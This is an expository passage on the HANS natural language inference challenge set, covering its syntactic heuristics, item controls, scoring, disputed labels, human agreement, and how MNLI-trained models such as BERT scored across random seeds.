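MV/RR stands for main verb or reduced relative. The main verb of the premise is "danced", and "paid in the office" is short for "who were paid in the office", though "paid" looks like the main verb at first. The senators receive money in the premise but pay it in the hypothesis.

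In the NP/Z subcase, the verb can take a noun phrase (NP) as its object or have no object (zero, or Z). In "presented the doctors arrived", "the doctors" seems to be the object of "presented" but is the subject of "arrived". A comma after "presented" would prevent the misreading, but HANS leaves it out.

Dropping a prepositional phrase from the object preserves entailment, so "The authors called the judges near the doctor" entails "The authors called the judges." If "The managers near" is dropped from the subject, the noun after "near" becomes the subject of the verb, and the shortened sentence no longer follows from the original.

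In the constituent subcases, the label depends mainly on the meaning of a single word.

| Label | Subcase | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Embedded under preposition | Because the lawyer slept, the doctors called the professors. | The lawyer slept. |
| Entailment | Outside embedded clause | Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced. | The judges danced. |
| Entailment | Embedded under verb | The president remembered that the actors performed. | The actors performed. |
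| Entailment | Conjunction | The lawyer danced, and the judge supported the doctors. | The lawyer danced. |
| Entailment | Adverbs | Certainly the lawyers resigned. | The lawyers resigned. |
| Non-entailment | Embedded under preposition | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. |
| Non-entailment | Outside embedded clause | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. |
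| Non-entailment | Embedded under verb | The tourists said that the actor called the banker. | The actor called the banker. |
| Non-entailment | Disjunction | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. |
| Non-entailment | Adverbs | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. |

("Preposition" here includes words such as "because" and "unless", which many grammars call conjunctions.)

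Each entailed constituent subcase has a non-entailed counterpart with much the same structure. Replacing "because" with "unless", "remembered" with "said", "and" with "or", or "certainly" with "probably" changes the label but barely changes the parse tree. A model with a poor grasp of syntax could therefore solve these items by learning which words commit a speaker to the truth of a clause. In the subject-object swap items, by contrast, the premise and hypothesis contain the same words in a different order. The constituent items thus test a different ability from most of the others, although all thirty subcases belong to one hierarchy of heuristics.

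The constituent label also depends on a choice of grammar. Some grammars group "the lawyers resigned" as a unit that combines with "certainly", while others attach the adverb, the subject and the verb phrase directly to the sentence, so the clause is not a unit of its own. HANS treats such clauses as constituents.

### Controls on the items

Because the three heuristics are nested, all 30,000 items meet the lexical overlap condition. To keep the results for each heuristic separate, McCoy and colleagues assigned each item to the narrowest heuristic that covers it. In the lexical overlap items, the hypothesis is never a subsequence or constituent of the premise, and in the subsequence items it is never a constituent. A model that rejects rearrangements of the premise's words but accepts unbroken runs of them should do well on the non-entailed lexical overlap items and badly on the other non-entailed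 items.

This makes the 5,000 non-entailed lexical overlap items useful on their own. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for discovering shortcuts in text classifiers, still reports accuracy on them separately as a direct test of the overlap heuristic. However, McCoy and colleagues point out that the sentences they chose for the subsequence heuristic may be inherently harder than those for the constituent heuristic, so a lower score on one group doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies more on that heuristic.

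Another control prevents models from succeeding by judging whether the hypothesis is plausible. If a test paired the premise "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because books don't read, without comparing it with the premise. Min and colleagues swapped subjects and objects in real MNLI sentences without checking the results, and obtained sentences such as "A lot of noise made the carriage".

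To avoid this in HANS, McCoy and colleagues took their core vocabulary from a list that Allyson Ettinger and colleagues compiled for an earlier study. Any noun on the list makes sense as the subject of any verb or the object of any transitive verb, so senators can mention artists and vice versa. Some templates needed other words, such as "book", which McCoy and colleagues checked by hand.

The last control concerns what a model could have learned about individual verbs. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but recognising this requires knowing that a clause can follow "believed". If the training data contained the verb only in sentences like "I believed the man", a model's mistake might reflect a gap in its knowledge of the verb rather than a heuristic. For subcases that depend on such knowledge, McCoy and colleagues used only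 verbs that appear in the MNLI training set at least 50 times with each pattern of objects or clauses that the item depends on.

This control ensures that the verb appears in the training data in the relevant uses, but not that any training pair's label depended on the difference between them. A model may have been trained on 50 sentences in which a clause follows "believed" without any label depending on whether the doctor believed the lawyer. Pairs whose labels do depend on this are extremely scarce in MNLI, as the count of 14 contradicting pairs indicates.

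### How HANS is scored

MNLI has three labels, but HANS has only two, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in many of its items. For example, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" does not entail the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge", but either of the other two MNLI labels could fit. The actor may have helped the judge in return, which makes the hypothesis neutral under the strict standard. However, someone reading the premise would normally assume that the help went one way, and could reasonably choose contradiction under the looser standard that MNLI's labellers used.

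A model trained on MNLI gives each HANS item three probabilities, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. McCoy and colleagues took the most probable label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. They could instead have added the neutral and contradiction probabilities before comparing them with the entailment probability. The two methods give different answers only when entailment is the most probable label but has a probability below 50%. For example, with 40% for entailment, 35% for neutral and 25% for contradiction, the first method gives entailment and the second gives non-entailment. The choice of method rarely mattered, because the models almost always gave more than 50% to one label.

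Half of the items are labeled entailment, so overall accuracy is the average of accuracy on the entailed and non-entailed halves. A model that always follows the lexical overlap heuristic gets all 15,000 entailed items right and all 15,000 non-entailed items wrong, so it scores 50% overall. Several other answering strategies also score 50%.

| Way of answering | Entailed half | Non-entailed half | Overall |
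|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap heuristic | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Subsequence heuristic, otherwise correct | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Constituent heuristic, otherwise correct | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Always non-entailment | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Random choice between two labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Random choice among MNLI's three labels | 33% | 67% | 50% |

The entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS need separate scores because the overall score can't distinguish a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic from one that guesses. The overall score can also make a serious weakness look mild. A model that labels every entailed item correctly but wrongly predicts entailment on half of the non-entailed items still scores 75%.

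Even with separate scores, HANS cannot show whether a model uses the lexical overlap heuristic or answers "entailment" to everything, because every HANS item meets the overlap condition. The model's MNLI score shows which it is, since a model that always answered "entailment" would get only about a third of MNLI right.

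## When a label fixed by construction is disputed

The HANS scoring program marks an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the label that came with the template. This is fair only if the template's writer analysed the pattern correctly, the analysis holds for every word that can fill a slot, and readers apply the same standard of entailment as the writer. The pattern behind "The lawyer near the actor ran" meets all three conditions. Some other HANS patterns meet them less clearly, and people judging HANS items quite often disagree with the official label.

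### "Unless" and "probably"

HANS pairs the premise "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors helped the bankers" with the hypothesis "The doctors helped the bankers" and labels the pair non-entailment. Speakers interpret "unless" differently. On a weak reading, the doctors helped if the authors did not see the students, and may or may not have helped otherwise. On a strong reading, the premise also means that the doctors did not help if the authors saw the students.

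| The authors saw the students | The doctors helped the bankers | Premise, weak reading | Premise, strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | False |
| Yes | No | True | True |
| No | Yes | True | True |
| No | No | False | False |

In the second row, the premise is true and the hypothesis is false on both readings, so the label is correct whichever reading is right.

The argument for the opposite label is based on what a speaker would normally mean. Someone who says "Unless the trains stopped early, Maria went home" probably believes that Maria went home, and mentions the trains as the one thing that could have prevented it. A reader who goes by what is likely would therefore accept the hypothesis. The past tense also allows a habitual reading, in which the doctors helped the bankers every day that the authors did not see the students. This suggests that there were such days,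 so the doctors helped at some point. The official label is still correct by the strict standard, since the authors may have seen the students every day.

"Probably the artists saw the authors" is a harder case. Its official label, with the hypothesis "The artists saw the authors", is also non-entailment, because something probable can turn out to be false. But NLI research has often used a looser definition, which Ido Dagan and colleagues wrote for the early entailment challenges. Under this definition, quoted in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader "would infer that h is most likely true". "Probably" means much the same as "most likely", so the hypothesis follows.

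The SNLI and MNLI prompts fall between the two standards, because workers had to write a sentence that was definitely true, but they could rely on common knowledge. This favours the official label, although a worker could easily have been less strict.

The word in the slot also affects how disputable the label is. McCoy and colleagues mention "supposedly" as another adverb of this kind, but a reader has much less reason to accept a clause that follows it. The choice of verb matters too when a verb introduces the clause. If "the tourists said that the actor called the banker", someone with no reason to doubt the tourists might conclude that the actor did call.

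### Swapped subjects and objects

With reversed passives, such as "The actor was helped by the judge" followed by "The actor helped the judge", the dispute is only over whether the pair is neutral or a contradiction. HANS merges these two labels, so it accepts both answers. As a result, a HANS score doesn't distinguish a model that predicts neutral from one that predicts contradiction.

Merging the labels doesn't help with a verb such as "met", which usually describes a mutual action. If the senators met the managers, then the managers met the senators, so the correct label for a pair that swaps subject and object is entailment.

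Min and colleagues ran into this problem when they swapped subjects and objects in MNLI sentences to make extra training data. They labelled every swapped sentence as neutral, but acknowledged that if "the buyer met the seller", the seller probably met the buyer too. They called their labels "somewhat noisy" and found that the noise did not reduce accuracy on MNLI.

A few wrong labels do more damage in a test. None of the HANS examples that McCoy and colleagues print has a verb like "met". If "met" were one of the 16 transitive verbs in the HANS program, and the program chose each equally often, about 62 of the 1,000 subject-object swap items would have the wrong label. A perfect reader would score only 94% on that subcase.

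### How people scored on HANS

To find out how difficult HANS is for people, McCoy and colleagues took 20 items from each of its 114 finer categories and collected five judgements on each item from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for a total of 11,400 judgements on 2,280 items. Each worker judged 57 items and ten controls. In five of the controls, the hypothesis repeated the premise, and in the other five it negated the premise, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" followed by "The doctor did not see the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 workers who got any control wrong, leaving 95. Three linguists who had not heard of the project also judged one item from each category.

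The 95 workers agreed with the official HANS label 76% of the time, and the linguists 97%. For comparison, McCoy and colleagues cite the 92% that *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports for crowd workers on MNLI. They conclude that HANS is harder for people than MNLI.

The linguists' 97% score is good evidence that most of the labels are right by the strict standard, which linguists learn in their training, but it doesn't confirm every label. The three linguists gave 342 judgements on HANS items, so they disagreed with the official label about ten times. All three could have rejected the official label throughout three categories and still scored 97%.

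The crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the non-entailed ones. The lexical overlap heuristic gets 100% of the entailed items right and 0% of the non-entailed ones. If workers had used it for a fifth of their judgements, and had been equally accurate on both groups the rest of the time, their accuracy would have been 20 percentage points higher on the entailed items. It was two points lower, so McCoy and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are unlikely to explain the human errors.

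Inattention would better explain the balance between the two labels. Someone who understands half of the items and guesses on the rest would get about 75% on both the entailment and the non-entailment items. However, each average covers fifteen subcases, and workers may have labeled too many items as entailment in some subcases and too few in others.

Discarding more than half of the workers certainly removed many careless ones, who spent 4.2 seconds on each example, compared with 8.9 seconds for those who stayed. A worker who clicks at random has about one chance in a thousand of passing all ten controls. But the rule probably removed some careful workers too, because even someone who gets each control right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of missing at least one. The 76% therefore describes the more attentive part of the crowd, and the whole crowd would probably have scored lower. The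 rejections also left an average of only 2.4 judgements per item.

The controls would not have removed workers who relied on word overlap. That heuristic gives the right answer when the hypothesis repeats the premise, and it does not apply to the negated sentences, which contain new words. So the selection of workers does not explain why the errors were so evenly balanced.

The comparison with MNLI is complicated because the 76% comes only from workers who passed a strict check, while Nangia and Bowman's 92% comes from non-experts who learned the task from brief instructions and 20 examples. McCoy and colleagues describe these non-experts as coming from the same population as their own workers. But *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that Nangia and Bowman used a different platform, Hybrid, to recruit for a related task in the same study.

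The same paper reports that the creators of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, measured human accuracy on some of its tasks by the majority vote of five workers. If Nangia and Bowman did something similar for MNLI, their 92% is the accuracy of groups, while the 76% on HANS is the average accuracy of individuals. If five people are each right 76% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 91% of the time. People tend to get the same sentences wrong, so a majority vote on HANS would probably raise accuracy by less. HANS also has two possible answers where MNLI has three, so guesses are right more often on HANS. The linguists' 97% shows that people can do well on the items, but the 16-point gap between the crowdworkers' scores on MNLI and HANS is a poor measure of how much harder HANS is.

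### Readers who keep a misreading

Some HANS items are difficult because they are garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to an analysis that later words rule out. The NP/Z items, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", are examples. "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is another garden-path sentence. On the correct analysis, "hunted" has no object, so the sentence doesn't specify what the man hunted.

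In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) tested whether readers give up their first analysis of a garden-path sentence once they have found the second. Students read a sentence at their own pace and, after it disappeared from the screen, answered a question such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The correct answer was always no. Each type of garden-path sentence had a comparison sentence that does not invite the misreading.

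| Garden-path sentence | Comparison sentence | Wrong "yes" after garden path | Wrong "yes" after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods. | 36.1% | 13.5% |
| While Susan wrote the letter that was long and eloquent fell off the table. | The letter that was long and eloquent fell off the table while Susan wrote. | 75.0% | 49.0% |
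| While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute spit up on the bed. | The baby that was small and cute spit up on the bed while Anna dressed. | 65.6% | 12.5% |

A reader can answer "yes" without misreading the sentence. If Susan was writing and a letter fell off the table, a reader could reasonably guess that she was writing the letter, and about half of the answers for the comparison sentence were "yes". Christianson and colleagues used "dressed" to exclude such guesses, because without an object the verb can only mean that Anna dressed herself. Readers rarely answered that she had dressed someone else when the clauses came in the other order, but they did so about two thirds of the time after the garden-path sentence. The experiment had only 16 participants, though the difference is very large.

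These readers had understood at least part of the sentence. In another of the experiments, with sentences such as "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor", students answered about 90% of the questions about the main clause correctly. They knew that the steak fell, but many also believed that Harry had chewed it. They were no less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) later used eye tracking to study the cause and gave their explanation in their paper's title, *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*.

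A reader who never corrects an initial misreading of "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" will answer that the actors presented the doctors. The subsequence heuristic gives the same answer, but the reader reached it by analysing the sentence incorrectly. The same reader would easily see that "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". The official label is correct because grammar determines what the sentence means. But people can't be expected to score 100% on such items, so occasional mistakes by a model are weak evidence that it uses a heuristic. In an NLI task the premise normally stays in view, so people probably make fewer of these mistakes than the students in Christianson's study did.

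### Disagreement that persists

Pavlick, who also co-wrote the HANS paper, and Kwiatkowski tested whether adding annotators makes the right answer clearer, as it should if annotators disagree only because some of them are careless. They used pairs from five NLI datasets, which did not include HANS. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was if the premise was true. After removing unreliable raters, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

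They reasoned that if a pair has one true answer and the rest is noise, its ratings should form a single cluster. For each pair they set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the others, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. In general, allowing extra clusters improved predictions of the ten ratings. Most pairs showed a consensus, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster, and for those pairs an average or a majority vote hides a real division of opinion.

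The label for one of the divided pairs depended on whether "confess that" commits the speaker to the truth of what follows. The HANS items with "remembered that" and "said that" require the same kind of judgement. Generating the hypotheses with a program does not seem to reduce disagreement. One of the five datasets consists mainly of natural premises with template-generated hypotheses, and its ratings varied about as much as those of the others.

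More context did not reduce disagreement either. In a smaller experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people fall back on the same default interpretations when they have little context. If so, the short, isolated sentences in HANS may reduce disagreement.

But a test that concentrates on one phenomenon can also expose disagreement that a mixed dataset hides. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports an attempt to collect NLI labels for phrases like "began the book", where the reader has to supply an activity such as reading. The annotators disagreed too much for the labels to be usable, and the paper attributes this to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. Applying the strict standard requires the same skill, because to see that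 "unless" does not guarantee the main clause, a reader has to imagine the situation in which the exception occurred.

Later studies collected many more labels per item. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) presents ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. For the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful", 25 people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

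Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, checked whether logical words such as "not", "most" and "only" account for such splits in ChaosNLI. They explained only a few percent of the variation between items. This is mildly reassuring for template sets, which rely heavily on these words. However, ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI items are limited to those on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The result also does not cover "unless", because Choi's program did not analyse conditionals.

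In a case study of NLI labels, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that annotators broadly agreed, and that their disagreements came largely from stable individual tendencies. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) found that many annotators often choose entailment when both sentences involve the same noun phrases, even if the hypothesis does not strictly follow. This looks rather like a human version of the overlap heuristic, and is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the balanced errors of the HANS crowd workers.

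*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors, where someone has an invalid reason for a label, from variation that reflects real ambiguity. Telling them apart requires the annotators' reasons as well as their labels. *EVADE* (2025) describes how annotators for a dataset called VariErr explained their choices, then judged in a second round whether the explanations supported the labels. By this test, somebody who thinks that the actors presented the doctors has made an error, while somebody who accepts "The artists saw the authors" because it is probably true has a valid reason under the looser definition. McCoy and colleagues don't report their crowd workers' reasons, so we can't tell how many of the 24% of answers that differed from the official labels were errors and how many reflected real ambiguity.

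Researchers disagree about what should replace the single label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to predict the whole distribution of human answers. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for identifying the kinds of ambiguity that produce the distribution. Neither proposal suits HANS very well, because its labels are claims about what follows by the strict standard, and such a claim can be true even if most readers reject it.

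A wrong answer therefore means different things in different subcases. Inferring "The artist mentioned the senators" from "The senators mentioned the artist" is wrong by either standard, but a model that infers a statement from the same statement preceded by "probably" may only be applying the looser one. The labels most open to this objection belong to three of the fifteen non-entailed subcases: adverbs, main clauses after words like "unless", and clauses after verbs like "said". These subcases contain 3,000 of the 15,000 non-entailed items, so a model that applied the looser standard to all of them and made no other mistakes would still score 80% on the non-entailed half.

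## How models trained on MNLI scored on HANS

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Three of the models each represent sentences in one of the three ways that had suggested the heuristics. The fourth, BERT, was among the best models on MNLI at the time. Much larger language models have since outperformed all four, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

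### What each model works with

Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis, compares them, and combines the results. It has no information about word order.

ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) is a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions, so it could in principle use word order.

SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) follows a parse tree to combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues supplied it with trees from the same parser that had produced the MNLI trees. They inspected the HANS trees and found them generally correct.

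BERT is a transformer, a type of network that relates all the words in its input to one another instead of processing them one at a time. In pretraining, it had learned to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence followed another. McCoy and colleagues then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on MNLI. The other three models were trained on MNLI alone.

Because DA ignores word order, it cannot solve some HANS items. For example, it cannot distinguish entailed passives from non-entailed ones, and it scored 100% on the entailed passives and 0% on the non-entailed ones.

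### The scores

The scores for HANS count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
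| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT answered "entailment" for about 93% of the HANS items. It was right on 97% of the entailed half and 12% of the non-entailed half, where it answered "entailment" for the other 88%. Its six scores average about 55%, close to the average from guessing, but guessing would give about 50% in every column. SPINN answered "entailment" for 94% of the items, and DA and ESIM did so for 98% or more.

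The models scored much higher on MNLI, which shows that they did not behave like this there. ESIM had access to word order but did no better than DA on HANS. McCoy and colleagues conclude that ESIM apparently did not use word order here, and that both models may have treated all three kinds of item as cases of lexical overlap.

### Where BERT did better

Most of BERT's few correct answers on the non-entailed half came from a handful of subcases. It scored 39% on conjunctions, where "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 25% on the lexical overlap items with prepositional phrases and 18% on those with relative clauses. But it scored 0% on passives and on subject-object swaps, which have the simplest sentences in the set.

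BERT's 39% on non-entailed conjunction pairs slightly overstates its ability to tell them from entailed ones. Conjunctions were also its worst subcase on the entailed lexical overlap items, at 77%, while it scored at least 98% on the other four. It therefore answered "entailment" for 77% of the conjunction pairs where this was right and 61% of those where it was wrong, which shows some ability to tell the two apart.

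The results for conditionals are odder. A sentence like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entails neither of its clauses. BERT was right about half the time when the hypothesis was "The doctor resigned", but scored 0% when it was "The lawyer danced". It had learned something about how "if" differs from words like "because", since it was right every time when one of those words introduced the clause and the clause did follow.

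Disputed labels do not explain BERT's low scores. BERT averaged 12.1% over all fifteen non-entailed subcases, and leaving out the three with the most disputable labels raises the average only to 12.7%.

### What SPINN's scores suggest

SPINN had the lowest MNLI score of the four models but the highest score on the non-entailed subsequence items, and it beat DA and ESIM on the non-entailed constituent items. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the parse trees helped. In "The managers near the scientist shouted", the words "the scientist shouted" do not form a unit in the tree, so SPINN never builds a representation of them as a phrase. They also point out that SPINN did worse than the others on the entailed constituent items, which suggests that it relied less on the heuristic that a premise entails its constituents.

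A model may answer "entailment" less often without being better at recognising when that answer is wrong. The table shows how often each model answered "entailment" when that answer was right and when it was wrong.

| Model | Subsequence: right / wrong | Constituent: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DA | 100% / 98% | 97% / 97% |
| ESIM | 100% / 98% | 99% / 99% |
| SPINN | 96% / 94% | 93% / 89% |
| BERT | 99% / 96% | 98% / 84% |

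On the subsequence items, SPINN distinguished the two labels no better than DA or ESIM. Its score was higher because it answered "entailment" a little less often, regardless of the correct label. On the constituent items, SPINN separated the labels slightly, by four points, while DA and ESIM did not separate them at all. This modestly supports the idea that trees help, and it comes from one trained copy of each model.

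### One hundred runs of BERT

A program that trains a neural network usually sets some of the starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at random and shuffles the training examples. Both depend on a random seed, a number that starts the program's random number generator. To find out how much this randomness matters, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times.

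Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and went through the MNLI training set three times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

The 100 models did almost equally well on MNLI, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8% on its development set, which was not used in training. On average, two of the models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and independent errors would agree on at most 73%. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on 526.

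Some of those 526 pairs have doubtful labels, and others resemble HANS items. In one of the latter, the premise is that a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis, which reuses many of the same words, is that he borrowed Whitebelly.

The models' scores were still similar on the entailed half of HANS, where every model scored at least 93% for each of the three heuristics. But their scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap items ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The next table compares the 100 runs with the single run from the original HANS experiment, which used the same pretrained BERT.

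| Non-entailed subcase | Original run | Lowest of 100 | Mean of 100 | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrases (lexical overlap) | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap) | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunctions | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 6% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
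| NP/Z | 10% | 2% | 6% | 13% |
| MV/RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" | 50% | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| Main clause beside "if" or "unless" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Clause after verbs like "said" | 22% | 2% | 17% | 42% |
| Disjunction | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The 0% on subject-object swap, one of the most striking results of the original experiment, is the lowest score in a very wide range. With a different shuffle of the same data, the same procedure could have produced a model that got two thirds of these items right. Someone who tested only that model would have reached a quite different conclusion about how BERT handles subjects and objects.

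Other findings were consistent across runs. No model scored above 4% on passives or 3% on disjunctions. None scored above 14% on the non-entailed subsequence items or 24% on the non-entailed constituent items. A model that matched the best score for all three heuristics would have averaged only 31% on the non-entailed half, so the strong bias toward predicting "entailment" was present in every run.

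The runs differed most on lexical overlap, where MNLI also gives the weakest support for the heuristics. This may be why chance affected those results more. More generally, McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well.

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning BERT could go wrong, but they had mostly studied runs that also do badly on the ordinary test. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traces much of that instability to optimisation difficulties that lead to vanishing gradients, where the signal that adjusts the weights becomes too small to be useful. The 100 runs did not have this problem. Every model learned MNLI about equally well, so no one could have told from the MNLI scores that the models differed.

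The four models in the original HANS experiment had been trained with three labels, so McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also retrained them with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. They described the results as similar, but BERT's score on the non-entailed lexical overlap items fell from 16% to 4%, and SPINN's on the non-entailed subsequence items rose from 6% to 14%. BERT's 12-point drop equals one standard deviation across the 100 runs, so it may have nothing to do with merging the labels.

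### Why 1,000 items do not give a stable score

Each HANS subcase has 1,000 items. If a model had a 19% chance of getting each swap item right, independently of the others, its score would have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. The actual standard deviation across the 100 runs was 17 points, the amount expected from a test with about five independent questions.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain how this can happen. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a model gets item *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. For a test with *N* items, the variance of its accuracy across random seeds is

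Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) × Σ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) × Σ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ),

where the second sum covers every pair of different items. The first term reflects how unstable the individual answers are, and it shrinks as the test grows. The second reflects how far the answers change together. If a model that gets one swap item right usually gets the others right too, more swap items do not make this term smaller.

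Zhou and colleagues trained BERT ten times and measured both terms. The table gives the square root of each term, in percentage points, so that both are on the same scale as accuracy.

| Test | Standard deviation of accuracy | Part from individual answers | Part from answers changing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |

Variation in MNLI scores comes about equally from answers that change independently and answers that change together, while nearly all the variation in HANS scores comes from answers that change together. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlation between answers to each pair of HANS items, the strong correlations formed blocks that matched the templates.

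BERT's results on some items from different templates were also correlated. In one of the two most closely linked items, the premise "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails the hypothesis "The author encouraged the lawyer". In the other, the premise "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail the hypothesis "The senators supported the manager". Because the correct answers differ, a general shift towards one answer can't explain why BERT tended to get both right or both wrong.

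The standard deviation of 1.51 points on HANS may seem small beside the 17 points for subject-object swap because it describes accuracy on the whole test. The non-entailed lexical overlap items are a sixth of HANS, so a 12-point change in accuracy on them moves the overall score by two points.

### Twelve challenge sets and eight models

Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on twelve challenge sets, with ten seeds per model. They trained the models on SNLI and MNLI together, so the HANS scores are not directly comparable with those of models trained on MNLI alone. Six of the models are listed below, with the mean and standard deviation of their overall accuracy. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much data, and XLNet is a transformer with a different pretraining task.

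| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 49.9 ± 0.2 |
| BERT-base | 84.7 ± 0.2 | 62.3 ± 1.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 72.4 ± 1.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.6 ± 0.1 | 72.5 ± 1.0 |
| XLNet-large | 89.5 ± 0.2 | 75.8 ± 1.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 ± 0.2 | 75.9 ± 1.0 |

ESIM's HANS score is the most stable in the table, but that stability is not a sign of skill, because a model that answers "entailment" to every example always scores exactly 50%.

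To compare tests of different sizes, Zhou and colleagues adjusted each standard deviation for the number of items and divided it by the same model's figure for MNLI. For BERT-base, this ratio was about 11 on HANS. The highest ratio was 27, for RoBERTa-large on a set of numerical reasoning problems. But some challenge sets were about as stable as MNLI, including the hard part of SNLI that Gururangan and colleagues had separated out. Most of the unstable sets had items generated from rules or templates.

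HANS scores also fluctuated within a single training run. Zhou and colleagues saved each model every 500 steps and found that accuracy on HANS rose and fell sharply while accuracy on MNLI changed smoothly. A model's HANS score can therefore depend on when training stops.

Choosing the saved version of the model more carefully barely reduced the variation in scores. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to choose the best saved version of BERT-base and tested it on the remaining 20%. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

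### Variation from pretraining

McCoy, Min and Linzen started all 100 runs from the same pretrained BERT, and suspected that repeating the pretraining would add variation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) tested this with five copies of BERT-large that differed only in their pretraining seed. Each copy was fine-tuned on MNLI 20 times, again giving 100 models.

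The models' accuracy on MNLI's main test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. On HANS, their scores differed more between pretrained copies than chance differences among fine-tuning runs would suggest. MNLI accuracy was almost useless for predicting which models would do well on HANS, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper concludes that a result on such a test describes only one trained model, and that conclusions about an architecture or a training method require results from models trained with several random seeds.

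In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times and fine-tuned each copy five times. Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy agreed on 88% of these items on average, compared with 82% for two models from different copies. On MNLI, agreement fell less, from 94% to 90%.

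### Comparing two models

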